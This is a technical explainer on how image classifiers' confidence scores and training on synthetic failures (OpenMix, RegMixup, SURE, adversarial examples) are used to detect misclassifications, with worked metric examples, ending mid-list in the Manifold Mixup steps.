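# Training classifiers on synthetic failures so that they can detect their own errors

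## How a classifier's confidence is used to catch its errors

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" for a photograph or "climbing stairs" for a video clip. Failure detection, or misclassification detection, is the task of deciding which of its predictions are wrong. Even a good classifier makes mistakes, and in medicine or driving they do far less harm if the system withholds doubtful predictions and hands those cases to a person or another sensor. To do this, the system needs a confidence score that tends to be low when the prediction is wrong.

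The simplest way to get such a score is to use a post-hoc detector, which applies a formula to the outputs of a normally trained network. Some researchers instead add artificial examples, called synthetic failures, to the training data and train the network to give low confidence on them. This requires retraining the model, so it is only worthwhile if it catches noticeably more errors than a post-hoc detector. The main question about the method is how many more it catches.

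### From an input to a probability

A neural classifier has two parts. The encoder turns the input into an embedding, a long vector of numbers (features) that describe it. A final layer turns the embedding into logits, one raw number per class, where a larger number favours that class. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, …, z_C of a problem with C classes into probabilities that sum to 1:

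pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. For example, if the classes are cat, dog and truck and an image has logits (4, 3, 1), the exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so the network predicts "cat".

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, where y is the true class. For the logits above, the loss is 0.35 if the image shows a cat, 1.35 if it shows a dog and 3.35 if it shows a truck. The loss reaches zero only at p_y = 1, which no finite logits produce, so training keeps raising the true class's logit relative to the others long after the network classifies a training example correctly. This is one reason networks become overconfident.

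Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how confident classifiers are when they are wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average was 86%, and the digit classifier gave random noise a confidence of 91%. These confidences can't be read as the chance of being right. Failure detection, however, depends less on the absolute level of confidence than on whether wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

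### Accepting and rejecting

Given a confidence function κ and a threshold τ, the system accepts the prediction for input x if κ(x) ≥ τ and rejects it otherwise. Engineers have used such reject options since at least the 1950s, when C. K. Chow worked on character recognition. A higher threshold leaves fewer accepted predictions and, if correct predictions tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, a smaller share of errors among them. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives an example from CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR-10. The network misclassified about 29% of all test images, but only about 6% of the half on which it was most confident.

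A classifier should reject two kinds of input. One is an in-distribution (ID) input that the network misclassifies even though the correct class is available, such as a blurry photo of a cat that a CIFAR-10 network labels "dog". The other is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, for which every available class is wrong. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a house number from the SVHN dataset shown to a CIFAR-10 network, which has no class for digits. The network assigned its top class a probability of 0.99, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph.

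Failure detection in the narrow sense covers only misclassified inputs from the known classes, such as a cat given the wrong label. A deployed system also receives out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, such as images of house numbers, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging both together. It uses two scores, each with its own threshold. The first is used to decide whether the input belongs to a known class, and the second whether to trust the label. Error rates are computed on a test set containing both kinds of input, and every accepted OOD input counts as an error.

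### Five post-hoc scores

Most post-hoc detectors in this literature are short formulas applied to the logits or the softmax probabilities. The table gives five common ones, with their values for the logits (4, 3, 1) and for the same logits with 5 added to each.

| Score | Formula | (4, 3, 1) | (9, 8, 6) | Confident when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | max pᵢ | 0.705 | 0.705 | high |
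| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 0.714 | 0.714 | low |
| MaxLogit | max zᵢ | 4 | 9 | high |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(zᵢ) | −4.349 | −9.349 | low |
| DOCTOR | (1 − Σ pᵢ²) / Σ pᵢ² | 0.766 | 0.766 | low |

MSP is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all the classes. DOCTOR (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) rejects an input when the ratio in the table exceeds a threshold. In that ratio, 1 − Σ pᵢ² is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the network's output distribution would differ. DOCTOR also has a second variant, (1 − MSP)/MSP, which is 0.418 here. It falls whenever MSP rises, so it puts inputs in exactly the same order as MSP. With only two classes, MSP, entropy and DOCTOR all give the same order. They can disagree only when there are three or more classes, because then it matters how the remaining probability is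 divided.

MaxLogit and energy behave differently, as the last two numeric columns show. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax untouched, so MSP, entropy and DOCTOR do not move, while MaxLogit and energy change a lot. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends MaxLogit for problems with many classes, because the number of classes does not affect an unnormalised logit. For energy, Liu and colleagues derive an identity that ties three of the scores together:

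ln(MSP) = energy + MaxLogit

In the example, adding the energy, −4.349, to the top logit, 4, gives −0.349, and exp(−0.349) is again 0.705. Familiar inputs tend to have a high top logit and a low energy, so the two signals partly cancel in this sum. This is the argument for using energy alone on OOD inputs. The CIFAR-10 photograph and the house number had almost the same MSP, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, replacing MSP with energy cut the average share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted from 51% to 33% across six OOD test sets.

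*TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get systematically larger logits even when the evidence in the image is no stronger, so raw energy partly measures which class the network picked. Energy's advantage on house numbers also need not carry over to blurry cats. The identity suggests why, since MSP depends on how far the top logit exceeds the others, which is roughly what one wants to know about a cat that might be a dog, while energy mostly reflects the overall size of the logits. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that plain MSP worked better than energy and MaxLogit on misclassified inputs.

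All five formulas treat the classes symmetrically, so their scores depend on the output values but not on which class has which value. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) compares a correct output of (0.65, 0.34, 0.01) with a wrong output of (0.34, 0.65, 0.01). The paper uses this example against entropy, but MSP and DOCTOR also give both outputs the same score, as do MaxLogit and energy if the logits are the same numbers in a different order. When a network produces the same confident output values for an error as it usually does for a correct answer, none of these formulas can detect the error. Detecting it requires a different source of information or a differently trained network.

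### Measuring a detector on ten predictions

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets two wrong. Here they are in order of confidence:

| Rank | Confidence | Prediction | Errors so far | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.96 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.93 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | wrong | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.86 | right | 1 | 0.167 |
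| 7 | 0.81 | right | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.74 | right | 1 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.66 | right | 1 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.52 | wrong | 2 | 0.200 |

**AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose ten predictions are ranked from most to least confident, and only the fifth and tenth are wrong. The eight correct and two wrong predictions form 16 pairs. Four correct predictions rank above the first error and all eight rank above the second, so the AUROC is 12/16 = 0.75. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, so ranking by confidence helped separate correct predictions from errors even though the confidence levels were badly inflated.

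**FPR95** is the share of wrong predictions accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the correct ones. Ninety-five per cent of eight is 7.6, so the threshold must accept all eight correct predictions, which sets it at 0.66. It then also accepts one of the two errors, so FPR95 is 50%. With two errors, FPR95 can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and it stays noisy on small test sets. OOD papers also report AUROC and FPR95, but for separating known-class from unknown-class inputs, so figures from the two tasks are not comparable.

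**AURC** is the area under the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the fraction of predictions accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. The last column of the table gives the risk at each level of coverage, and AURC is the average of that column. The ten entries sum to 0.946, so AURC is 0.0946. A lower AURC is better. Papers usually multiply it by 1,000, which would give 94.6 here. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) call AURC the foremost metric for classifiers with a reject option in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*.

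An error at rank j raises the curve from that point on, so in a list of n predictions it adds (1/j + … + 1/n)/n to the AURC. In the list above, an error at rank 1 would add 0.293, the one at rank 5 adds 0.085, and the one at rank 10 adds 0.01. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the large-sample version, in which each error has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the fraction of inputs with lower confidence, so confident errors dominate. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes this for giving too much weight to a few high-confidence failures. AURC also doesn't measure how serious an error is in practice. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with the same ranked sequence of correct and incorrect predictions get the same AURC, however serious the mistakes of one of them are.

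**E-AURC**, or excess AURC, is the model's AURC minus the lowest AURC possible with the same number of errors. That minimum occurs when the two errors have the lowest confidence, which gives (1/9 + 2/10)/10 = 0.0311. So E-AURC is 0.0946 − 0.0311 = 0.0635.

For a large test set with error rate r, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv approximate this minimum with an integral. A perfect ranking makes no errors until coverage reaches 1 − r. Beyond that point every further prediction is wrong, so after accepting an extra fraction x the risk is x/(1 − r + x). Integrating from x = 0 to x = r gives

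lowest AURC ≈ r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

On the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images, the exact sum was 0.04802 and the integral was 0.04800. For ten predictions, the integral is a crude approximation, giving 0.0215 instead of 0.0311.

### Accuracy leaks into AURC

For a model with a small error rate r, the minimum AURC is close to r²/2, so halving the error rate cuts the minimum to roughly a quarter, from 0.0215 at 20% errors to 0.0052 at 10%. If the confidence scores were random, the error rate among accepted predictions would be about r at every coverage, so AURC would also be about r. A more accurate model therefore gets a lower AURC with a perfect ranking, with a random one, and usually with anything in between.

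The ten predictions show how misleading this can be. Suppose a slightly better model gets the tenth one right and nothing else changes, so the only error left is at rank 5. AURC improves from 0.0946 to 0.0846. Yet AUROC drops from 0.75 to 0.44, worse than chance, because five of the nine right predictions now rank below the error. FPR95 rises from 50% to 100%. Unlike AURC, E-AURC also worsens, rising from 0.0635 to 0.0746.

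On real data, the minimum can be a large part of the AURC. For MSP on CIFAR-100, Corbière and colleagues report an AURC of 113.2 and an E-AURC of 51.9 (both times 1,000), so more than half of the AURC reflects the network's accuracy and would remain even if the ranking were perfect. On CIFAR-10, where the network makes far fewer mistakes, the AURC is 12.7 and the E-AURC is 8.7.

However, *Overcoming Common Flaws* notes that E-AURC still depends on accuracy. By the formula above, random confidence scores give an E-AURC of about −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is 0.179 at 20% errors and 0.095 at 10%, even though the ranking is equally worthless in both cases. AUROC does not depend directly on the share of errors, but it can still shift when a model's accuracy changes, because the errors that remain may be easier or harder to spot.

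A post-hoc detector does not change the classifier's predictions, so any gain in AURC over MSP on the same network comes from a better ranking of those predictions by confidence. Training the classifier on extra examples, such as synthetic failures, can change both its accuracy and its ranking, and AURC alone does not separate the two effects.

### Why not train on real errors?

One way to improve on a fixed formula is to collect the network's mistakes and train a second network to recognise them. Corbière, Thome and colleagues did roughly this with ConfidNet in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). They trained a classifier as usual and froze it, then trained a small auxiliary network to predict the true class probability from the classifier's features. The true class probability is the softmax probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.

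The probability that the classifier gives the correct class is a good target for the auxiliary network because it can show whether the prediction is right. If it is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher probability, so the prediction is right. If it is below 1/C, where C is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the prediction is wrong. Between those values the prediction can be right or wrong, although on CIFAR-10 the overlap was very small. The correct class is unknown at test time, so the auxiliary network has to estimate this probability from the features.

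ConfidNet beat MSP by modest margins, reducing FPR95 from 47.5% to 44.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.9% to 63.0% on CIFAR-100. A shortage of training errors limited the gains. The CIFAR-100 classifier got 95.56% of its training images right but only 65.96% of the validation images, so errors were much rarer in the auxiliary network's training data than in new images.

A classifier has a higher error rate on held-out images, which it has not memorised, but a small held-out set can still contain fewer errors than the training set. Corbière and colleagues tried setting aside 10% of the data as a source of errors. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. A 4.4% error rate on 45,000 of them gives about 2,000 errors, and a 34% error rate on the other 5,000 gives about 1,700. Using the held-out images raised the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, where higher is better, only from 73.68%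 to 73.85%. On MNIST, where a simple network was more than 97% accurate on both sets, it lowered the area from 57.3% to 33.4%. A larger held-out set would contain more errors, but the classifier would be worse because it would have less data to train on.

Scarce errors also make the training set imbalanced. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) trained correctness predictors on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, using three existing loss functions, including ConfidNet's. The predictors accepted nearly all the correct predictions, but also nearly all the wrong ones. Correct predictions so outnumber errors in the training set that a predictor can output "trustworthy" almost every time and rarely be wrong. This result is weaker evidence than a poor AUROC would be, because it depends on fixed cut-offs, and a predictor that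 fails at its cut-off might still rank inputs usefully. Luo and colleagues proposed a new loss function that pushes correct and wrong predictions further apart, which makes better use of the few errors available but does not supply more.

As classifiers improve, they make fewer mistakes for an error detector to learn from. Granese and colleagues give this shortage as a reason not to train a separate detector. Zhu and colleagues could not use ConfidNet's method on their more accurate networks, which made almost no training errors, so they made the comparison on an older architecture.

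In the ConfidNet experiments, training the auxiliary network on the true class probability worked better than training it on a plain right-or-wrong label (49.94% against 47.95% on CIFAR-10, on the same precision-recall measure). Corbière and colleagues suspect that a graded target carries more information per example, which matters most when few examples are failures.

They ended their 2019 paper by proposing to generate errors artificially, perhaps with adversarial training. In the 2020 version, they suggested aggressive data augmentation, which means distorting training images until the network struggles with them. Later methods create the doubtful examples directly. OpenMix blends training photographs with photographs from other classes. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues swap blocks of features between two types of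 input, such as video and optical flow.

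## Synthetic failures made by mixing and generating images

The simplest synthetic failures are distorted training images, which Corbière and colleagues suggested in 2020. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) had already used them to train a classifier that outputs a separate confidence value with each prediction. When the network made no errors on its training images, it started giving low confidence to images it should classify easily. Random cropping, flipping and Cutout, which masks part of the image, prevented this by keeping enough training images difficult.

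In ordinary classifier training, however, the target for a masked image of a cat is still 100% "cat", so the loss still pushes the network towards full confidence. The methods below change the target as well as the image.

### Outlier exposure

*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) trained a classifier to be less confident on artificial images from outside its classes. The images came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network is trained to tell them from real ones. The loss includes a penalty that pulls the classifier's output on generated images towards the uniform distribution, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. The generator has to make images that look realistic and leave the classifier uncertain. Its images therefore end up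 near the boundary of the training distribution, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, dropped the generator and used existing photographs of other things. For a training image x of class y and an auxiliary image x′, the loss is

−ln p_y(x) − (w/C) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(x′)

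where w is 0.5 in the image experiments. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is w times the average of the losses the network would get on x′ if each class in turn were the true one. For the cat, dog and truck logits (4, 3, 1) those losses are 0.35, 1.35 and 3.35, which average 1.68. The lowest possible average is ln 3 = 1.10, when all three classes have a probability of 1/3. An auxiliary photograph of a teapot therefore pushes the three logits towards each other.

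Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned normally trained classifiers with this loss for ten epochs (passes through the training data). For CIFAR, they used auxiliary images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR. They tested the networks on outliers from other datasets. At a threshold that caught 95% of those outliers, the share of images flagged by mistake fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100.

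The choice of auxiliary images greatly affected outlier detection. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new outliers. GAN images, made with Lee and colleagues' code, raised the AUROC for detecting outliers on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to only 89.6%, while further fine-tuning on real photographs raised it to 97.2%. This test was harder for the GAN than Lee and colleagues' original one, because they had tuned a separate network for each kind of test outlier, while Hendrycks and colleagues used a single network for all of them.

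The variety of outliers mattered more than their quantity. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and 85.1% with thirty. Adding more classes barely helped. Using only 50,000 of the web images also reduced performance very little.

Some methods avoid the auxiliary collection. *CODEs* (2021), for example, makes its outlier images from the training data alone and suppresses the network's predictions on them.

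### Adding a reject class

All of this work targeted OOD inputs. When Zhu and colleagues tested outlier exposure on misclassified images from known classes, MSP became worse at detecting them. They attributed this to the uniform target, which also lowered confidence on correct predictions, and to the auxiliary images, which look too different from the images a classifier gets wrong. Their method, OpenMix, changes both the target and the auxiliary images.

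OpenMix replaces the uniform target with a reject class. It adds one logit to the final layer, so the softmax covers C + 1 outputs, and the extra output means "do not trust this input". If the training classes are cats, dogs and trucks, outlier exposure trains the network to give all three equal probability for a teapot. With a reject class, the network can put the probability on the fourth output instead.

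Hendrycks and colleagues had tried a reject class with outlier exposure and found it less competitive for OOD detection than the uniform target. The case for a reject class therefore depends on whether it helps detect misclassified inputs, and Zhu and colleagues gained little there by simply labelling auxiliary photographs as rejects. An auxiliary photograph of a teapot, for example, looks nothing like a blurry cat that the network misclassifies as a dog. To reject teapots, the network only needs to learn features that separate them from animals and trucks, and those features don't help it reject the blurry cat.

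Synthetic failures can also be too close to ordinary images. In *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025), outliers made by rotating CIFAR-10 photographs overlapped with normal images, which hurt detection on classes such as planes and cars. Replacing them with outlier exposure images fixed the problem. A rotated plane is still a plane, so labeling it an outlier trains the network on false information. A soft label reduces this conflict because it can leave part of the probability on the true class.

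### OpenMix step by step

OpenMix builds each synthetic failure from one training image and one auxiliary image. Each training step on CIFAR goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 labelled training images and an equal number of auxiliary images, and pair them up.
2. For each pair, draw a weight λ between 0 and 1 from the Beta(α, α) distribution with α = 10.
3. Blend the two images pixel by pixel, as λ × training image + (1 − λ) × auxiliary image.
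4. Give the blend a soft label with λ on the true class of the training image and 1 − λ on the reject class.
5. Compute the cross-entropy on the unblended training images, add γ times the cross-entropy on the blends, and update the weights. Zhu and colleagues set γ to 1 on CIFAR and 0.5 on ImageNet.

The Beta distribution is a standard way to draw random proportions. When both parameters equal α, it is symmetric around 0.5, and α controls how tightly the draws cluster there. At α = 10, about 95% of them fall between 0.29 and 0.71, so nearly every blend contains a substantial share of both images.

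Mixing a photograph of a cat with one of a teapot at λ = 0.6 produces a picture that looks like a double exposure. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat image and 50 in the teapot image becomes 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140. With the outputs ordered cat, dog, truck, reject, the soft label is (0.6, 0, 0, 0.4).

Suppose the network gives this blend the logits (4, 3, 1, 2). The softmax probabilities are 0.644, 0.237, 0.032 and 0.087, and the loss is

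−0.6 ln 0.644 − 0.4 ln 0.087 = 1.24

The lowest possible loss is 0.67, which the network reaches when its output equals the soft label. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability minus the target:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.032 | 0.087 |
| Soft label | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Slope | 0.044 | 0.237 | 0.032 | −0.313 |

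Training lowers logits with a positive slope and raises those with a negative one. Here it mainly raises the reject logit and lowers the dog logit, and it barely changes the cat logit. With the ordinary label "cat", the cat slope would be 0.644 − 1 = −0.356, and training would make the network even more confident.

At test time, the predicted label is the most probable of the C original classes, and the confidence is that class's probability. In Zhu and colleagues' formula, the softmax still covers all C + 1 outputs, so any probability on the reject class lowers the confidence. For the logits (4, 3, 1, 2), where the last is the reject logit, the confidence is 0.644. Dropping the reject logit before applying the softmax would raise it to 0.705.

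Zhu and colleagues attribute the benefit to the blends filling sparsely populated regions between classes. Ordinary training pulls each image towards a region where the network is confident of its class. Few training examples end up between these regions, so the network never learns to be uncertain there, even though ambiguous test images tend to fall there. The blends' soft labels teach it that uncertainty.

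The method needs a lot of extra data. For CIFAR, Zhu and colleagues took 300,000 auxiliary photographs, six times the number of training images, from a collection that excludes the CIFAR classes. Over 200 epochs, the network trains on about ten million blends, so each auxiliary photograph is used about 33 times, usually with a different partner and a different λ. For ImageNet, they trained on random sets of 100, 200 and 500 classes and used an equal number of other ImageNet classes as auxiliary data.

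The auxiliary images don't need labels, but they must exclude the known classes. If cats are a known class, for example, auxiliary images of cats would teach the network to reject cats. Web photographs are plentiful, but a comparable collection may not exist for a medical scanner or a LiDAR sensor. Post-hoc detectors such as MSP don't need such a collection.

### Blending two training images

OpenMix adapts an older technique, *mixup* (2017), which needs no auxiliary data. *mixup* introduced blending two training images and their labels to make classifiers generalise better. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, a blend of 60% cat and 40% truck gets the target (0.6, 0, 0.4), with no reject class. The blending was meant to make the network's output change steadily between training examples.

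*RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that Mixup improved accuracy but made outliers harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy rose from 96.1% to 97.0%, but its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers dropped from 96.0% to 87.5%. Mixup trains only on blends, so the network is almost never trained on an unmixed image with a single label. It learns to give somewhat lower confidence to every input, which narrows the gap between familiar and unfamiliar ones.

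Most of the blends are also so weak that they hardly look ambiguous. Researchers who tune α for accuracy usually end up near 0.2, because stronger blends look too unlike test images. At that value, about two thirds of the draws give one of the two images more than 90% of the weight.

RegMixup keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds the loss on blends as a second term of equal weight. Because the network still trains on clean images, it can tolerate much stronger blending, and tuning now selects an α of 10 or 20. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy rose to 97.5% and the AUROC for house numbers to 96.7%. When Pinto and colleagues faded one image into another, the entropy of the RegMixup network's output was low near both originals and high in between, whereas a network trained with Mixup had raised entropy almost everywhere.

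OpenMix uses the same two-part loss and the same α as RegMixup, but its blends represent a different kind of uncertainty. A RegMixup blend of a cat and a dog resembles an image that could be either, as many misclassified images are, and its target divides the probability between those two classes. An OpenMix blend is more like a cat behind irrelevant clutter, and its target moves probability away from the known classes. Neither is obviously the better stand-in for a real error. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, OpenMix had the lower AURC, though the margin on CIFAR-100 was small.

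Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SURE*, use RegMixup as one ingredient of a larger recipe. They set its α to 10 and combine it with four other techniques:

- **Correctness ranking loss** compares two training images using the network's record on them during training. If c is the share of times the network has classified an image correctly so far and s is its current confidence, the penalty is max(0, |cᵢ − cⱼ| − sign(cᵢ − cⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ)). For records of 0.9 and 0.5 and confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, it is 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35, which pushes the two confidences further apart.
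- **A cosine classifier** computes each logit from the angle between the embedding and a vector that represents the class, so the length of the embedding has no influence. An ambiguous image lies at similar angles to several classes and gets similar logits for them.
- **Sharpness-aware minimisation** looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change to them.
- **Stochastic weight averaging** averages the network's weights over the later part of training, from epoch 120 of 200.

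The ranking loss makes up for the shortage of training errors by using those from earlier in training, since a network that finishes with almost no errors has usually made plenty before then. SURE as a whole needs no auxiliary images.

With a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, the full recipe cut AURC (times 1,000) on CIFAR-100 from 69.4 to 45.8 and raised accuracy from 75.9% to 80.5%. The gain in accuracy alone lowers the minimum possible AURC, calculated by formula, from 31.8 to 20.4, which accounts for nearly half of the improvement. The AUROC rose from 87.0% to 88.7%.

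Li and colleagues also report a lower AURC for SURE than for OpenMix on both CIFAR datasets. This may not mean that auxiliary images are unnecessary, because OpenMix as first published lacks SURE's two optimisation techniques, sharpness-aware minimisation and weight averaging. When Zhu and colleagues added both, OpenMix reached an AURC of 1.70 on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, about level with SURE's 1.79.

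More recent work goes beyond misclassified images taken under familiar conditions. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues extend the recipe to out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and call the result SURE+. *TrustLoRA* (2025) addresses failure detection when the known classes change in appearance, which also makes them harder to tell from unknown ones.

### Adding generated images to the training set

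Blended images look artificial, whereas modern generative models can produce realistic images in any quantity. In *Breaking the Limits of Reliable Prediction via Generated Data*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used generated images as extra training data, not as deliberate failures. They tested whether a much larger training set makes a network's confidence more reliable, as measured by calibration, misclassification detection and OOD detection.

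Past a certain point in training, a network's confidence becomes worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones, even while its test accuracy is still rising. Cheng and colleagues found that a large number of generated images can eliminate this form of overfitting, which is one reason to expect them to help. With a very large number, a ResNet-18 sometimes performed about as well as a vision transformer (a newer design) pre-trained on a substantial set of real images.

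If plain extra data can improve confidence estimates, some of the benefit of OpenMix or RegMixup may come from showing the network more varied images rather than from the soft labels.

Classifiers trained on realistic synthetic images can still have unreliable confidence on hard inputs. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares models trained on synthetic images with models trained on real ones. Some of the synthetic-data models matched their real-data counterparts at out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, but calibration got worse on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

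Factory inspection tests more directly whether artificial failures resemble real ones. *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (2026) trained a classifier only on synthetic defects and tested it on real defects in transport containers. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. On texture images from MVTec AD, a standard inspection benchmark, the same approach reached 0.995, level with a classifier trained on a tenth of the real defects.

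The study also compared the directions in which synthetic and real defects shift an image's representation. For one type of container, the two directions were 73° apart, not far from the 90° that would mean they had nothing in common. Groups of images with larger angles tended to have lower AUROC. Finding defects is a different task from finding a classifier's errors, but OpenMix faces the same risk, because its method doesn't ensure that a cat blended with a teapot resembles the cats that a network misclassifies.

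### Provoking real errors with adversarial images

One way to reduce that risk is to alter images until the classifier makes a mistake. An adversarial image is a normal image with a tiny change, often invisible, calculated to mislead a particular network. Although the image is artificial, the network's error is real, so researchers can check whether the network got it right instead of guessing how doubtful the example should be.

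*Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (Han and Zhang, 2024) uses such errors to train a separate error detector, called the mentor, for a classifier called the mentee. The mentee stays frozen, as in ConfidNet. The mentor is a full image network that receives the same picture as the mentee and has two outputs. One predicts whether the mentee's answer is right, and the other imitates the mentee's class probabilities. The loss puts more weight on imitation early in training and shifts toward predicting correctness later.

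Han and Zhang trained mentors of the same design on three kinds of data: ordinary held-out images, images with mild corruption such as blur or speckle noise, and adversarial images from four attack methods. Every training batch contained equal numbers of the mentee's right and wrong answers. They split the original photographs 70/30 between training and test sets, so no photograph contributed to both.

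Each mentor's score is the average of its accuracy on the mentee's right answers and its accuracy on the mentee's wrong answers, so guessing gives 50%. This score was then averaged over one set of ordinary images, four corrupted sets and four adversarial sets. Among mentors trained on a single kind of image, those trained on adversarial images did best on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Training on all three kinds was only slightly better than training on adversarial images alone.

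The size of the change mattered. With one attack on CIFAR-10, mentors scored 74.3% when the attack could alter each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, but only 49.7% at 8/255. Han and Zhang's explanation is that slightly altered images lie close to the mentee's decision boundary (the points in image space where its prediction switches from one class to another), while heavily altered images lie further away and reveal less about where the boundary is. Lee and colleagues had wanted their GAN to produce images near a boundary for a similar reason.

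For the final version, SuperMentor, Han and Zhang used a vision transformer trained on the mildest setting of that attack. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the mentee, the scores were:

| Detector | Average score |
|---|---|
| SuperMentor | 70.4% |
| Steep slope loss (Luo and colleagues) | 66.7% |
| MSP, threshold 0.7 | 65.1% |
| Entropy | 63.0% |
| ConfidNet | 59.3% |

Han and Zhang conclude that the source of the errors matters more than the choice of loss function. The table supports this only weakly, because SuperMentor differs from the other trained detectors in its design and loss as well as its data. The comparison between mentors of the same design is better evidence, but four of the nine test sets consist of adversarial images, which favours a mentor trained on them. On one adversarial test set, SuperMentor scored 73.1% against 64.7% for the best alternative, a wider gap than in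 the overall average. The scores depend on a fixed cut-off for each detector, so they can't be compared with the AURC and AUROC figures for OpenMix or SURE.

Han and Zhang also tested whether a mentor trained on one classifier's errors could predict another's. A mentor trained on the errors of a ResNet-50 predicted those of a vision transformer almost as well, and vice versa. The two classifiers seem to fail on many of the same images, so a mentor may be learning which images are hard in general as much as the weaknesses of one network. Its training data could then be reused for other classifiers. But the method still requires running a second full network alongside the classifier, unlike OpenMix or a post-hoc score such as MSP.

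## Synthetic failures made by swapping features

Some classifiers take several types of input, or modalities, at once. A car may combine a camera image with a LiDAR scan, a cloud of points measured by laser. Making synthetic failures for such a classifier is harder than blending photographs. OpenMix would need a large auxiliary collection of paired recordings from unknown classes, which rarely exists. Pasting a foreign object into the training data is also awkward, because the object has to appear at the same place in the image and the point cloud. *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives these difficulties as reasons to work on embeddings instead of raw inputs.

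An embedding is a list of numbers whatever the sensor, so the same operation can work on video, sound and laser points, and it needs only the ordinary training data. It also adds little computation, because the encoders have already computed the embeddings for the ordinary loss. The extra work is to change some numbers and run the final layer again, whereas OpenMix has to run the whole network on every blended image. However, nobody can look at an altered embedding and judge whether it resembles a real failure, as they can with a blended photograph.

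Manifold Mixup, PatchUp, PROSER and NP-Mix combine features from different training examples, such as a clip of someone running and a clip of someone walking, to produce embeddings that lie between two classes. Feature Mixing and Multimodal Feature Swapping (MFS) instead exchange features between the modalities of a single example, such as the video and sound of one clip, so that the two modalities match less well.

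### Combining features from different examples

Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, moved the blending of *mixup* from the pixels to the inside of the network. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a layer at random from a chosen set, which may include the input itself.
2. Run two batches of labelled images through the network up to that layer.
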